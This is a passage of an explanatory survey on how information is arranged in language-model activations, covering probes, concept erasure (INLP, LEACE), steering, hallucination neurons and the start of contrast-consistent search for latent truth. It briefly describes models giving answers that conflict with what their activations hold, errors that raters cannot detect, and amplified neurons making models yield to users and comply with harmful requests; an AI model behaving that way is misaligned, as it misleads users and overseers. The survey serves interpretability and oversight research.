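# Whether behaviour-relevant information in neural network activations is concentrated in a few dimensions or spread out

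## What concentrated and spread-out information mean, and how each is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces one activation at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each activation often contains several thousand numbers. A small classifier trained on activations, called a probe, can often predict properties of the input or the upcoming output, such as whether a statement is true, whether a reply is deceptive, or whether the model will refuse a request.

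A successful probe shows that an activation contains the information, but not how the information is arranged. It might be in a few of the activation's numbers, in one weighted sum of thousands of them, or spread across many such sums. The arrangement determines how much of the activation a monitor has to watch, and whether someone can delete one piece of information without damaging other information. Much of the debate concerns truth, particularly contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without using labels.

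### Activations, neurons and directions

In a transformer, the design language models are built on, each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. The activation at layer ten is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first ten layers.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers who work on probes often use "neuron" broadly to mean any single coordinate of that point. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, and it usually mixes many neurons with different weights. An activation's value along a direction is the sum of each neuron's value multiplied by its weight. A subspace consists of all the linear combinations of a set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set.

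*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually uses "neuron" in a narrower sense, for a coordinate that the architecture singles out, for instance because the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The residual stream has no such coordinates. One could rotate its axes and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. So a finding that some property involves many coordinates of the residual stream depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes, and it is weaker evidence than the same finding in a layer whose axes the architecture singles out.

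### Sparse, low-dimensional and diffuse

Information is sparse when only a few units of a specified basis carry it. The units may be neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Information is low-dimensional when it lies in a subspace much smaller than the whole activation space, regardless of which neurons that subspace involves. It is diffuse when it is spread across so many units or directions that many different subsets of them each carry much of it.

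A signal can be low-dimensional and still be spread across many neurons. Suppose the activations for true and false statements cluster around two centres, +v and −v, in a space of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The vector v is three units long and spread equally across all the neurons, so it contributes 3/√4096, or about 0.047 units, to each.

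The two classes form bell curves when projected onto the direction of v, centred at +3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of one. A classifier with a threshold halfway between them errs only when noise moves a point more than three units towards the other class, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A single neuron's activations form bell curves centred at +0.047 and −0.047, which overlap almost completely. For a set of k neurons, the part of v within the set has length 3√(k/4096), and the best accuracy is Φ(3√(k/4096)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

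| Neurons available | Length of the signal in them | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 52% |
| 64 | 0.375 | 65% |
| 819 (a random fifth) | 1.34 | 91% |
| 2,048 (a random half) | 2.12 | 98% |
| 4,096 | 3 | 99.9% |

One could cut the neurons into five separate fifths and each would classify 91% of statements correctly. By the neuron count this is about as diffuse as a signal can be. Yet every direction at right angles to v carries no information at all about the label, so the signal is exactly one-dimensional. Now put the same three-unit vector on one neuron. The right direction still gives 99.9%, but a random fifth of the neurons has only one chance in five of including the neuron that counts, and without it the classifier is guessing. Accuracy along the best direction cannot tell the two cases apart, whereas accuracy on random subsets can. (Real neurons share some of their noise,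 so adding neurons usually helps less than the table suggests.)

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a property corresponds to a direction. In Elhage and colleagues' formulation, if features 1, 2 and so on are present in an input with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one feature. Their main argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist largely of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

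Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Several transformers provide counterexamples to the strong version by arranging the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which needs two dimensions however the axes are rotated. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because finding one feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't show that others aren't.

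Dimension counts call for care because a linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues also describe linear probes trained on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same activations. A claim such as "truth is one-dimensional" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of truth.

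Superposition is the leading explanation of why a feature would involve many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, but with some interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

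Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are not enough to show superposition, because information can be spread over many neurons without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network whose features are all orthogonal, and so not in superposition, still has such neurons if its features are rotated away from the neuron axes. The paper also shows that when two features do share a single dimension, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

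Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove the same gap mathematically in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are active in any one input. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to recover the features. If linear probes have to recover every feature, the number must grow nearly with the square of k. Their framework gives each feature two vectors, a representation vector along which the feature shifts the activation and a probe vector that recovers its value. The probe vector for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vector for "happy", but the two representation vectors may overlap heavily. So the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the network stores it.

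### Reading

The most direct way to count dimensions is to limit how many a probe can use. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) project activations down to d dimensions and train the projection together with a small nonlinear classifier. Their estimate of the dimension is the smallest d that brings accuracy within five percentage points of that achieved with the full activation. To count neurons, they start with a trained probe and repeatedly delete the neuron whose removal reduces performance least, without retraining the probe. Their neuron count is therefore an upper bound, since a new probe trained on the remaining neurons might need fewer.

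An ordinary linear probe for two classes does not count the dimensions that carry the information. It computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the activation x plus a constant, and compares the result with zero. It uses only the part of x that lies along the single direction w, whatever the activations look like, so its success cannot show that the information is one-dimensional.

Suppose a model's activations for statements about cities shift by +a when the statement is true and −a when it is false, and those for statements about arithmetic shift by +b or −b in the same way. Let a and b be at right angles, each with a length four times the standard deviation of the noise. Truth then occupies two dimensions, one for each topic. But a probe along a + b still classifies 99.8% of the mixed statements correctly, because true statements from both topics average about +2.8 standard deviations along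 it and false ones about −2.8. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would report a single truth direction.

### Erasing

In concept erasure, researchers alter the activations until no probe of a given class can recover the property, then measure how much they had to remove. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The procedure trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses from every activation, and repeats this with a new classifier on what remains until classifiers do no better than guessing. They tested it on word embeddings (fixed vectors for single words), using the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two genders had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered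 gender 85.0% of the time.

The number of rounds INLP needs does not show how many directions the gender subspace has, so it does not support Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for two gender classes, deleting one direction was enough to make linear classifiers fail. That direction was the difference of means (the line from the average activation of one class to the average of the other). INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds for the same result. Some of INLP's apparent advantages on other measures of bias were side effects of deleting so much, since adding random deletions after the single targeted one reproduced them.

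INLP needs extra rounds because a classifier's direction generally differs from the difference of means. Suppose two neurons have class centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and noise with a standard deviation of 1 on one neuron and 2 on the other. The best probe gives the less noisy neuron four times the weight of the other and reaches 98.7% accuracy. One round of INLP deletes that probe's direction, but the class centres still differ along the remaining direction, so a second probe reaches 77%. Deleting the line between the centres instead would leave the second probe at chance, because the classes differ only along that line.

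*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the general result behind this. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss (a family that includes the usual training losses for probes) if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class mean never raises the average loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the predictor gives the same output for each and cannot beat a constant guess. The paper also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the class means must be equal.

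For two classes there is only one difference of means, so removing one direction is enough to reduce linear probes to chance, however the information is spread. For c classes, at most c − 1 directions need to be removed. So if deleting one direction reduces a linear probe for truth to chance, this does not show that information about truth is concentrated. The theorem guarantees the same result for every binary label on the data used to fit the deletion, including labels whose information is spread over a thousand dimensions.

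LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. With δ for the difference of means, μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix (which records how neurons vary together), the formula for two classes reduces, if Σ is invertible, to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE rescales the score of a least-squares probe to get the fraction, then subtracts that fraction of δ, the difference of means, from the activation. So it measures along the probe's direction and corrects along δ. Garg and colleagues describe the same pairing of a probe vector with a representation vector.

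In the cities and arithmetic example, LEACE deletes the direction a + b. True and false statements then have identical averages, so a linear probe on the mixed collection fails. Along a − b, however, true city statements are still at +2.8 and false ones at −2.8, while the signs are reversed for arithmetic. A probe trained on city statements alone still gets 99.8%. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar result in embeddings of chest X-rays. After LEACE removed information on whether a patient had a chest tube, an attack that tried to recover it across the whole collection did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

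He and colleagues also warn about how people check an erasure. The guarantee covers the data used to fit the eraser, but it does not automatically extend to new data, and it does not apply to nonlinear probes. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and lower values mean reversed predictions. After LEACE, a probe trained to the optimum on the fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is not evidence of anything else. The theorem concerns average loss, whereas AUROC depends on how pairs are ranked, so some linear scores can still be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal.

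Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, set a stricter standard for what counts as a concept's subspace. The rest of the space should hold no information about the concept (erasure), and the subspace should hold all of it (encapsulation). Deleting the subspace should leave other information intact (stability), and the subspace should contain nothing besides the concept (containment). Correlations complicate even the erasure condition. If a text used the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, number could be inferred from the verb, so erasing all information about number would also mean erasing which verb was used. Guerner and colleagues therefore measure information under an artificial distribution in which the concept part of an activation and the remainder vary independently.

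### Changing behaviour

A probe can recover information that the network never uses, so researchers test what the network uses by changing activations during a computation and observing the effect on the output.

Erasure is one such intervention, and its results depend heavily on how many dimensions it deletes. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech, in 18 categories, from single layers of the language model BERT. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and classifiers could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common tag. The damage to BERT's word predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more believable, because deleting 360 dimensions harms much besides grammar. Probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers, so the information is easiest to read in a different place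 from where removing it does the most harm.

They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger models, one layer after another, so that later layers could not use what a single deletion had missed. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between neurons raised the loss to 3.24. Using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

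Steering experiments test one direction r at a time. Researchers add a multiple of r to the activation, giving x + αr, to see whether the behaviour appears, or subtract the activation's component along r, giving x − (x·r)r, to see whether it disappears. If the addition works, a push along r is enough to produce the behaviour, but other directions may have the same effect, and the network may normally use one of those instead. Suppose that the later layers of the 4,096-neuron example respond to the component along v. Moving an activation from the false centre to the true one takes a push of 6 units along v. A push on a single neuron must be 64 times as large, or 384 units, to change that component by the same amount. A push spread evenly over a random fifth of the neurons needs about 13 units. Many directions can therefore steer the behaviour, but they differ in how large a push they need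 and how much damage it does.

Steering also assumes that the effect grows steadily with α. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), interpretable features often behave this way over a useful range, but almost certainly not all features in transformer language models are clean, scalable directions.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), due to Atticus Geiger and colleagues, extends the test to k dimensions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate variable in the computation, such as "the model stores whether the subject is plural". The model then processes two inputs that differ in that variable. DAS rotates both activations, replaces k coordinates of one with those of the other, rotates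 back, and lets the model finish. Training adjusts the rotation until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Because the swapped values come from a real input, the researcher does not have to choose how far to push the activation. However, the method needs a hypothesis in advance, and training searches for whatever subspace produces the desired change. A successful swap of one dimension shows that one dimension can control the behaviour, but the model may still keep copies of the same information elsewhere.

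### Transfer

Transfer means that a probe trained on one dataset works on another. A probe trained only on cities points along a, and it scores 50% on arithmetic because b is at right angles to a. Its direction can therefore be mistaken for truth in general. A probe trained on both topics scores 99.8% on both, so it finds a single direction even though truth occupies two dimensions in this example. If b pointed partly against a, the city probe would do worse than guessing on arithmetic, with an AUROC below 0.5.

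A probe can have a high AUROC but low accuracy on a new dataset. Suppose the new activations are all shifted toward the "true" end of the probe's direction. The probe may still rank every true statement above every false one, giving an AUROC of 1, but label all of them true if the old threshold is kept. This counts as successful transfer only if the user can set a new threshold.

### Ranking by variance and training on labels

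Many dimension counts start from principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, without using labels. The first is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

In the 4,096-neuron example, the first principal component happens to lie along the signal direction v. With both classes equally common, the variance along v is 10 (9 from the gap between the classes and 1 from noise), against 1 in every other direction. If we add 50 other sources of variation, such as topic or sentence length, each at right angles to v and with a variance of 25, v drops to 51st place. A probe restricted to the top 50 components then performs at chance, while a probe on the top 51 reaches 99.9% accuracy. Counting principal components would therefore give 51 dimensions, although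 a direction trained on labels needs only one, which accounts for about 0.2% of the total variance. If v were at an oblique angle to the other sources, the signal could be scattered over many components and accuracy would climb gradually as components were added. The information would then look spread out, but only because of the choice of components. Multiplying one neuron's values by a hundred can also put that neuron at the top of the ranking without adding any information about the label.

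Training on labels has the opposite weakness, because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,000 points, even if the labels are random. A count of dimensions from labelled data therefore means little unless the researcher tests the directions on held-out examples.

Huang and Hahn provide some evidence on whether high-variance subspaces correspond to anything the network computes. They divided the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into subspaces and ran five tests based on variables whose role earlier work had traced. In each test they swapped one subspace at a time between inputs and scored how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, with zero meaning an even spread. Subspaces built from principal components averaged 0.38 or 0.32, depending on the order of the components, and random subspaces averaged 0.21. Subspaces that their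 own method found, without labels and by a criterion other than variance, averaged 0.71.

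## Grammar and single neurons: few dimensions, many neurons

Grammar was an early test case for counting the dimensions and neurons that carry information, because linguists have hand-labelled large collections of text and mostly agree on the labels. The first results come from language models that are now several generations old. Researchers have since looked for small sets of neurons behind behaviour such as hallucination, where a model gives a fluent but false answer.

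### Parts of speech in ten dimensions or fewer

Hernandez and Andreas studied two language models, ELMo, whose activations contain 1,024 numbers, and BERT, whose activations contain 768. They trained probes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated sentences, for three tasks: assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech (such as "plural noun"), assigning one of 45 labels to the grammatical relation between two linked words, and predicting which words are linked. They tested limits of 1 to 32 dimensions, then 64, 128 and so on, with the five-point allowance described earlier. As a control, they repeated the tasks with arbitrary labels, for example by giving every distinct word a random part of speech. The ranges below cover three layers of ELMo and five of BERT.

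| Task | Accuracy | Dimensions needed | Dimensions needed with arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 81–93% | 4–10 | 26–256 |
| Relation between linked words | 83–93% | 3–6 | 24–512 |
| Which words are linked | 37–84% | 11–21 | 7–23 |

A linear probe can use up to 44 directions to separate 45 labels, but only one to separate two, so a count of ten or fewer is a real finding about the activations. The nonlinear classifier applied to the projection explains little of this result, although it could have packed many classes into a few dimensions. In BERT's fourth layer, a linear probe reached 90% accuracy on the full activation and 88% on the six chosen dimensions. The five-point allowance probably lowers the count somewhat, because a probe can misclassify rare parts of speech and stay within it. The third task is weaker evidence, since the arbitrary labels needed no more dimensions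 than the real ones. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control, which had only three possible labels, was too easy.

To find out whether BERT uses these dimensions, they looked for the smallest subspaces that separate kinds of noun (singular from plural, for instance) and kinds of verb, which had four and three dimensions respectively. They deleted each in turn from BERT's last layer and had BERT fill in a missing noun or verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Without the noun subspace, the gap in probability between the correct and incorrect forms shrank for nouns but hardly changed for verbs. Without the verb subspace, it shrank for verbs but hardly changed for nouns. Neither deletion did much to BERT's ability to choose the right part of speech. The probability of any noun in the subject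 slot fell from 85% to 82% without the noun subspace, and the probability of any verb in the verb slot fell from 54% to 50% without the verb subspace. Deleting the larger subspaces that INLP finds lowered these probabilities to 74% and 38%.

Each deletion acts as a control for the other, so this is decent evidence that BERT relies on three or four dimensions out of 768 for subject-verb agreement. But the test used only 39 sentences, in four variants each, and covered only the last layer, just before the output step, so it doesn't show which dimensions the earlier layers use.

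Which dimensions a network ends up using seems to depend largely on chance. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, compared BERT models that had trained on the same data from five random starting points. The subspaces for a given task lay more than 80 degrees apart, which is close to a right angle. Models that shared a starting point but had slightly different training data were only about 60 degrees apart. So even if two models both store parts of speech in ten dimensions, a probe from one is unlikely to work on the other. (The paper fixed each subspace's dimension at the number of classes, so it provides no new count of the fewest dimensions needed.)

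### The same information across hundreds of neurons

Hernandez and Andreas then counted whole neurons instead of directions. They could reduce BERT's 768 neurons to 512 without a significant loss of accuracy on parts of speech, but accuracy on relations between words began to fall as soon as they removed neurons. These counts are upper bounds and come from the residual stream, so they are weak evidence that the information needs so many neurons.

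Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, instead picked neurons at random and trained a new probe on each random set. They tested 30 image-recognition models and no language models, mostly at the last layer before the output. All the models had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The probes had to classify images from four other datasets: CIFAR10 (10 classes), CIFAR100 (100), Oxford-IIIT-Pets (37) and Flowers (102).

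Their measure is the share of neurons one can discard at random while keeping a fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy:

DR = 1 − f/n.

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest number of neurons that, when chosen at random, reach on average δ times the accuracy of the whole layer. They estimated each average from five random sets. With δ = 0.9, three of the models scored as follows.

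| Model | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 | Pets | CIFAR100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On CIFAR10, a probe using a random tenth of ResNet50's neurons keeps 90% of the full layer's accuracy, and one using a random fifth comes within 5% of it. On Flowers, a probe needs four fifths of the neurons to keep 90%. Probes need more neurons throughout on the two datasets with about a hundred classes.

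The 4,096-neuron example from the previous section would score 0.82 on this measure, since about 740 random neurons give 90% of the full accuracy, even though its signal is one-dimensional. The same signal placed on a single neuron would score 0.20. This is above zero because sets without that neuron still give 50% accuracy by chance, which raises the average. Accuracy would then jump between 50% and 99.9% from one random draw to the next, whereas Nanda and colleagues found very little variation between draws. The information in these layers is therefore spread across many neurons, but this doesn't show that it occupies more dimensions than the task requires. A linear probe for ten classes uses at most nine directions, and one for 102 classes at most 101, which may partly explain why Flowers needs so many more neurons.

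Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, made the information more diffuse. In a ResNet50 trained this way, a random tenth of the neurons scored above 0.9 against the full layer on centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two random tenths scored about 0.8 against each other, whereas the ordinary ResNet50 needed random fifths to reach that level. Training on a larger version of ImageNet also increased the redundancy. Dropout made almost no difference, although switching off random neurons during training might be expected to spread information out. Layer width mattered a great deal. When Nanda and colleagues gave ResNet50 a final layer of only eight neurons, a probe needed nearly all of them.

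In their experiments, random sets of neurons did much better than the same number of random mixtures of all the neurons. In the 4,096-neuron example, however, the two would do equally well because the noise is equally strong in every direction. The neurons of these image models must therefore matter somewhat as axes, even though no small group of them is indispensable.

### A few very large coordinates

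Random neurons also did roughly as well as the same number of top principal components once the set included more than about 20% of the layer's neurons. Comparisons like this depend on how variance is distributed, and in transformers a few coordinates can account for most of it. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) called these coordinates rogue dimensions and found them in the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which each have 768 coordinates per activation.

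They looked mainly at cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two activations u and v are:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖).

In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The cosine similarity of two words is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The large coordinate adds about 180² = 32,400 to the dot product, while all the others add only about 460 to each vector's squared length. If the large coordinate were constant, any two words would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, whatever they meant. In XLNet's eleventh layer, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average similarity between random words, and in GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97%.

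The rogue dimensions vary, so they affect which words look alike, whereas a constant coordinate would only raise all the similarities together. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones. They also set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, deleting the coordinates that dominated the similarities hardly changed the predictions. This mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarities and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

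Rogue dimensions also distort counts of principal components. A component that mostly tracks punctuation can explain 99% of the variance, making it look as if the model represents its input in one dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel correct for this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, similarities in the late layers matched human judgements of word meaning about as well as those in the middle layers, although earlier studies had concluded that late layers lose this information. Deleting the top few principal components, another common remedy, is riskier because it can remove the signal, which was the top component in the 4,096-neuron example.

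Rogue dimensions also weaken the argument that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If training favoured no particular axes, one coordinate would be very unlikely to stand out by a factor of 200. Neuron counts in the residual stream are therefore more meaningful than one would expect from the architecture, though still harder to interpret than counts in a layer with a nonlinearity.

### Neurons chosen for one feature

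Testing random subsets of neurons shows how widely information is available, but not whether a few well-chosen neurons would do as well as hundreds of random ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons in seven Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes limited to at most k neurons, with k from 256 down to 1, on more than 100 features such as the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. They took activations from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and apply a nonlinear function to each neuron.

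In the middle layers they found single neurons that seem to track the context. One is active on French text. Another, in the one-billion-parameter model, responds to the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go. An even spread cannot explain these results, because no single neuron in the 4,096-neuron example exceeds 52% accuracy. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, doing the same raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can evidently be an excellent indicator of French even when the model barely depends on it.

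In the early layers, by contrast, many neurons responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, so no single neuron reliably indicated it. Summing the activations of three such neurons, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. This pattern is expected under superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues believed it was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

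Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech changed little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some features also split into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

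That possibility makes a count of neurons hard to interpret. If a probe for "athlete" needs five neurons, the model may store the concept in superposition, or it may have one neuron for each of five sports. Even a single neuron with an excellent score can mislead. One appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a search for the smallest sufficient set of neurons may miss those that duplicate neurons already chosen.

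### Hallucination neurons and the 2026 replications

That last warning applies to the best-known recent claim that a few neurons carry a behaviour. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. While the model produced the words of its answer, they measured the length of the vector each feed-forward neuron added to the residual stream, as a fraction of the length of the layer's whole output. They trained a probe on these values with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes and drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

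The H-Neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, or about 35 out of 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B. On new trivia answers, half of them false, the H-Neuron probes were right 70–84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56–68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron probes were also right 66–76% of the time on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, they scored between 72% and 97% for five models but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

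Even about 35 randomly chosen neurons from Gemma 3 4B gave 62% accuracy, so many other neurons must carry weaker evidence of a false answer. H-Neurons may be the few best indicators of a signal spread across many neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3. With larger factors, the models generally accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful requests more often. The effect was not uniform. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, giving in to objections first became more common and then less common as the factor grew. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply, but acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying them is not enough for effective control.

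Two studies from 2026 have tested these claims. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues reproduced the detection result with a modified procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions, but four gave only 0.63 on questions drawn from web searches. Cavus and colleagues report that some of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5 with a different quantity, the gain in accuracy over random neurons.

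More importantly, they found that the chosen neurons have many substitutes. Of the 22 neurons they examined across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. The L1 penalty makes the choice between such neurons nearly arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is |1| + |0| = 1 for weights of 1 and 0, and also 1 for weights of ½ and ½, so it doesn't favour including both, and small chance differences in the data determine which one stays. An L2 penalty adds up squared weights, so it is only ½ for the even split, and both neurons stay in. When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2, at most a quarter of the L1 neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. Refitting the L1 probe on resampled data also changed the selection, and two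 selections typically shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

No neuron was selected for all three datasets. Even so, a probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, and every other transfer between the datasets was also better than chance. Different sets of neurons can therefore carry much the same signal, as they would if the signal were low-dimensional but spread across many neurons.

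Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer between more distant tasks. They trained H-Neuron probes on five models and six subjects, including law, financial sentiment, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 across subjects. Law and science transferred to each other fairly well (0.70 and 0.72), while a probe trained on code in one model gave mostly reversed predictions on moral judgement (0.21). Some of these tests had as few as 26 examples. In several of the tasks, the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a "hallucination" is just a wrong choice, and the neurons that predict it may well differ from those that predict invented facts.

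The evidence that H-Neurons cause false answers is weak. Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling their activations had no significant effect either. Cavus and colleagues found small but statistically significant effects. Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% in Gemma on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% in MedGemma on biomedical questions. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to H-Neurons. If H-Neurons promote false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy instead. Some of the drop may come from refusals, which Cavus and colleagues' scoring rules count as wrong, or from general damage to the model, which they did not test for. Both 2026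 studies measured accuracy and did not repeat the compliance tests, so they neither confirm nor refute Gao and colleagues' claim about compliance.

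## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth without labels

The probes for grammar and hallucination learned from labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to search for a direction for truth without any labels.

### The problem

A language model's output can be false even when its activations contain the right answer. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues argue that making models larger won't fix this by itself, because the problem is the training objective, not the model's capabilities. A supervised probe could read the answer from the activations, but training it requires labels, which people can supply only for questions they can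 answer.

Collin Burns explains the purpose of the research in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). His example is a future model that predicts news articles from their publication dates so well that it has more information about the world than any human. A method that needs no labels works the same way whether or not people know the answers, so Burns thinks that success on questions people can check is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. He also points out a gap in this argument, which is that current models may represent only what a human would call true, while a more capable model might also represent what the model itself computes to be true.

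### The method step by step

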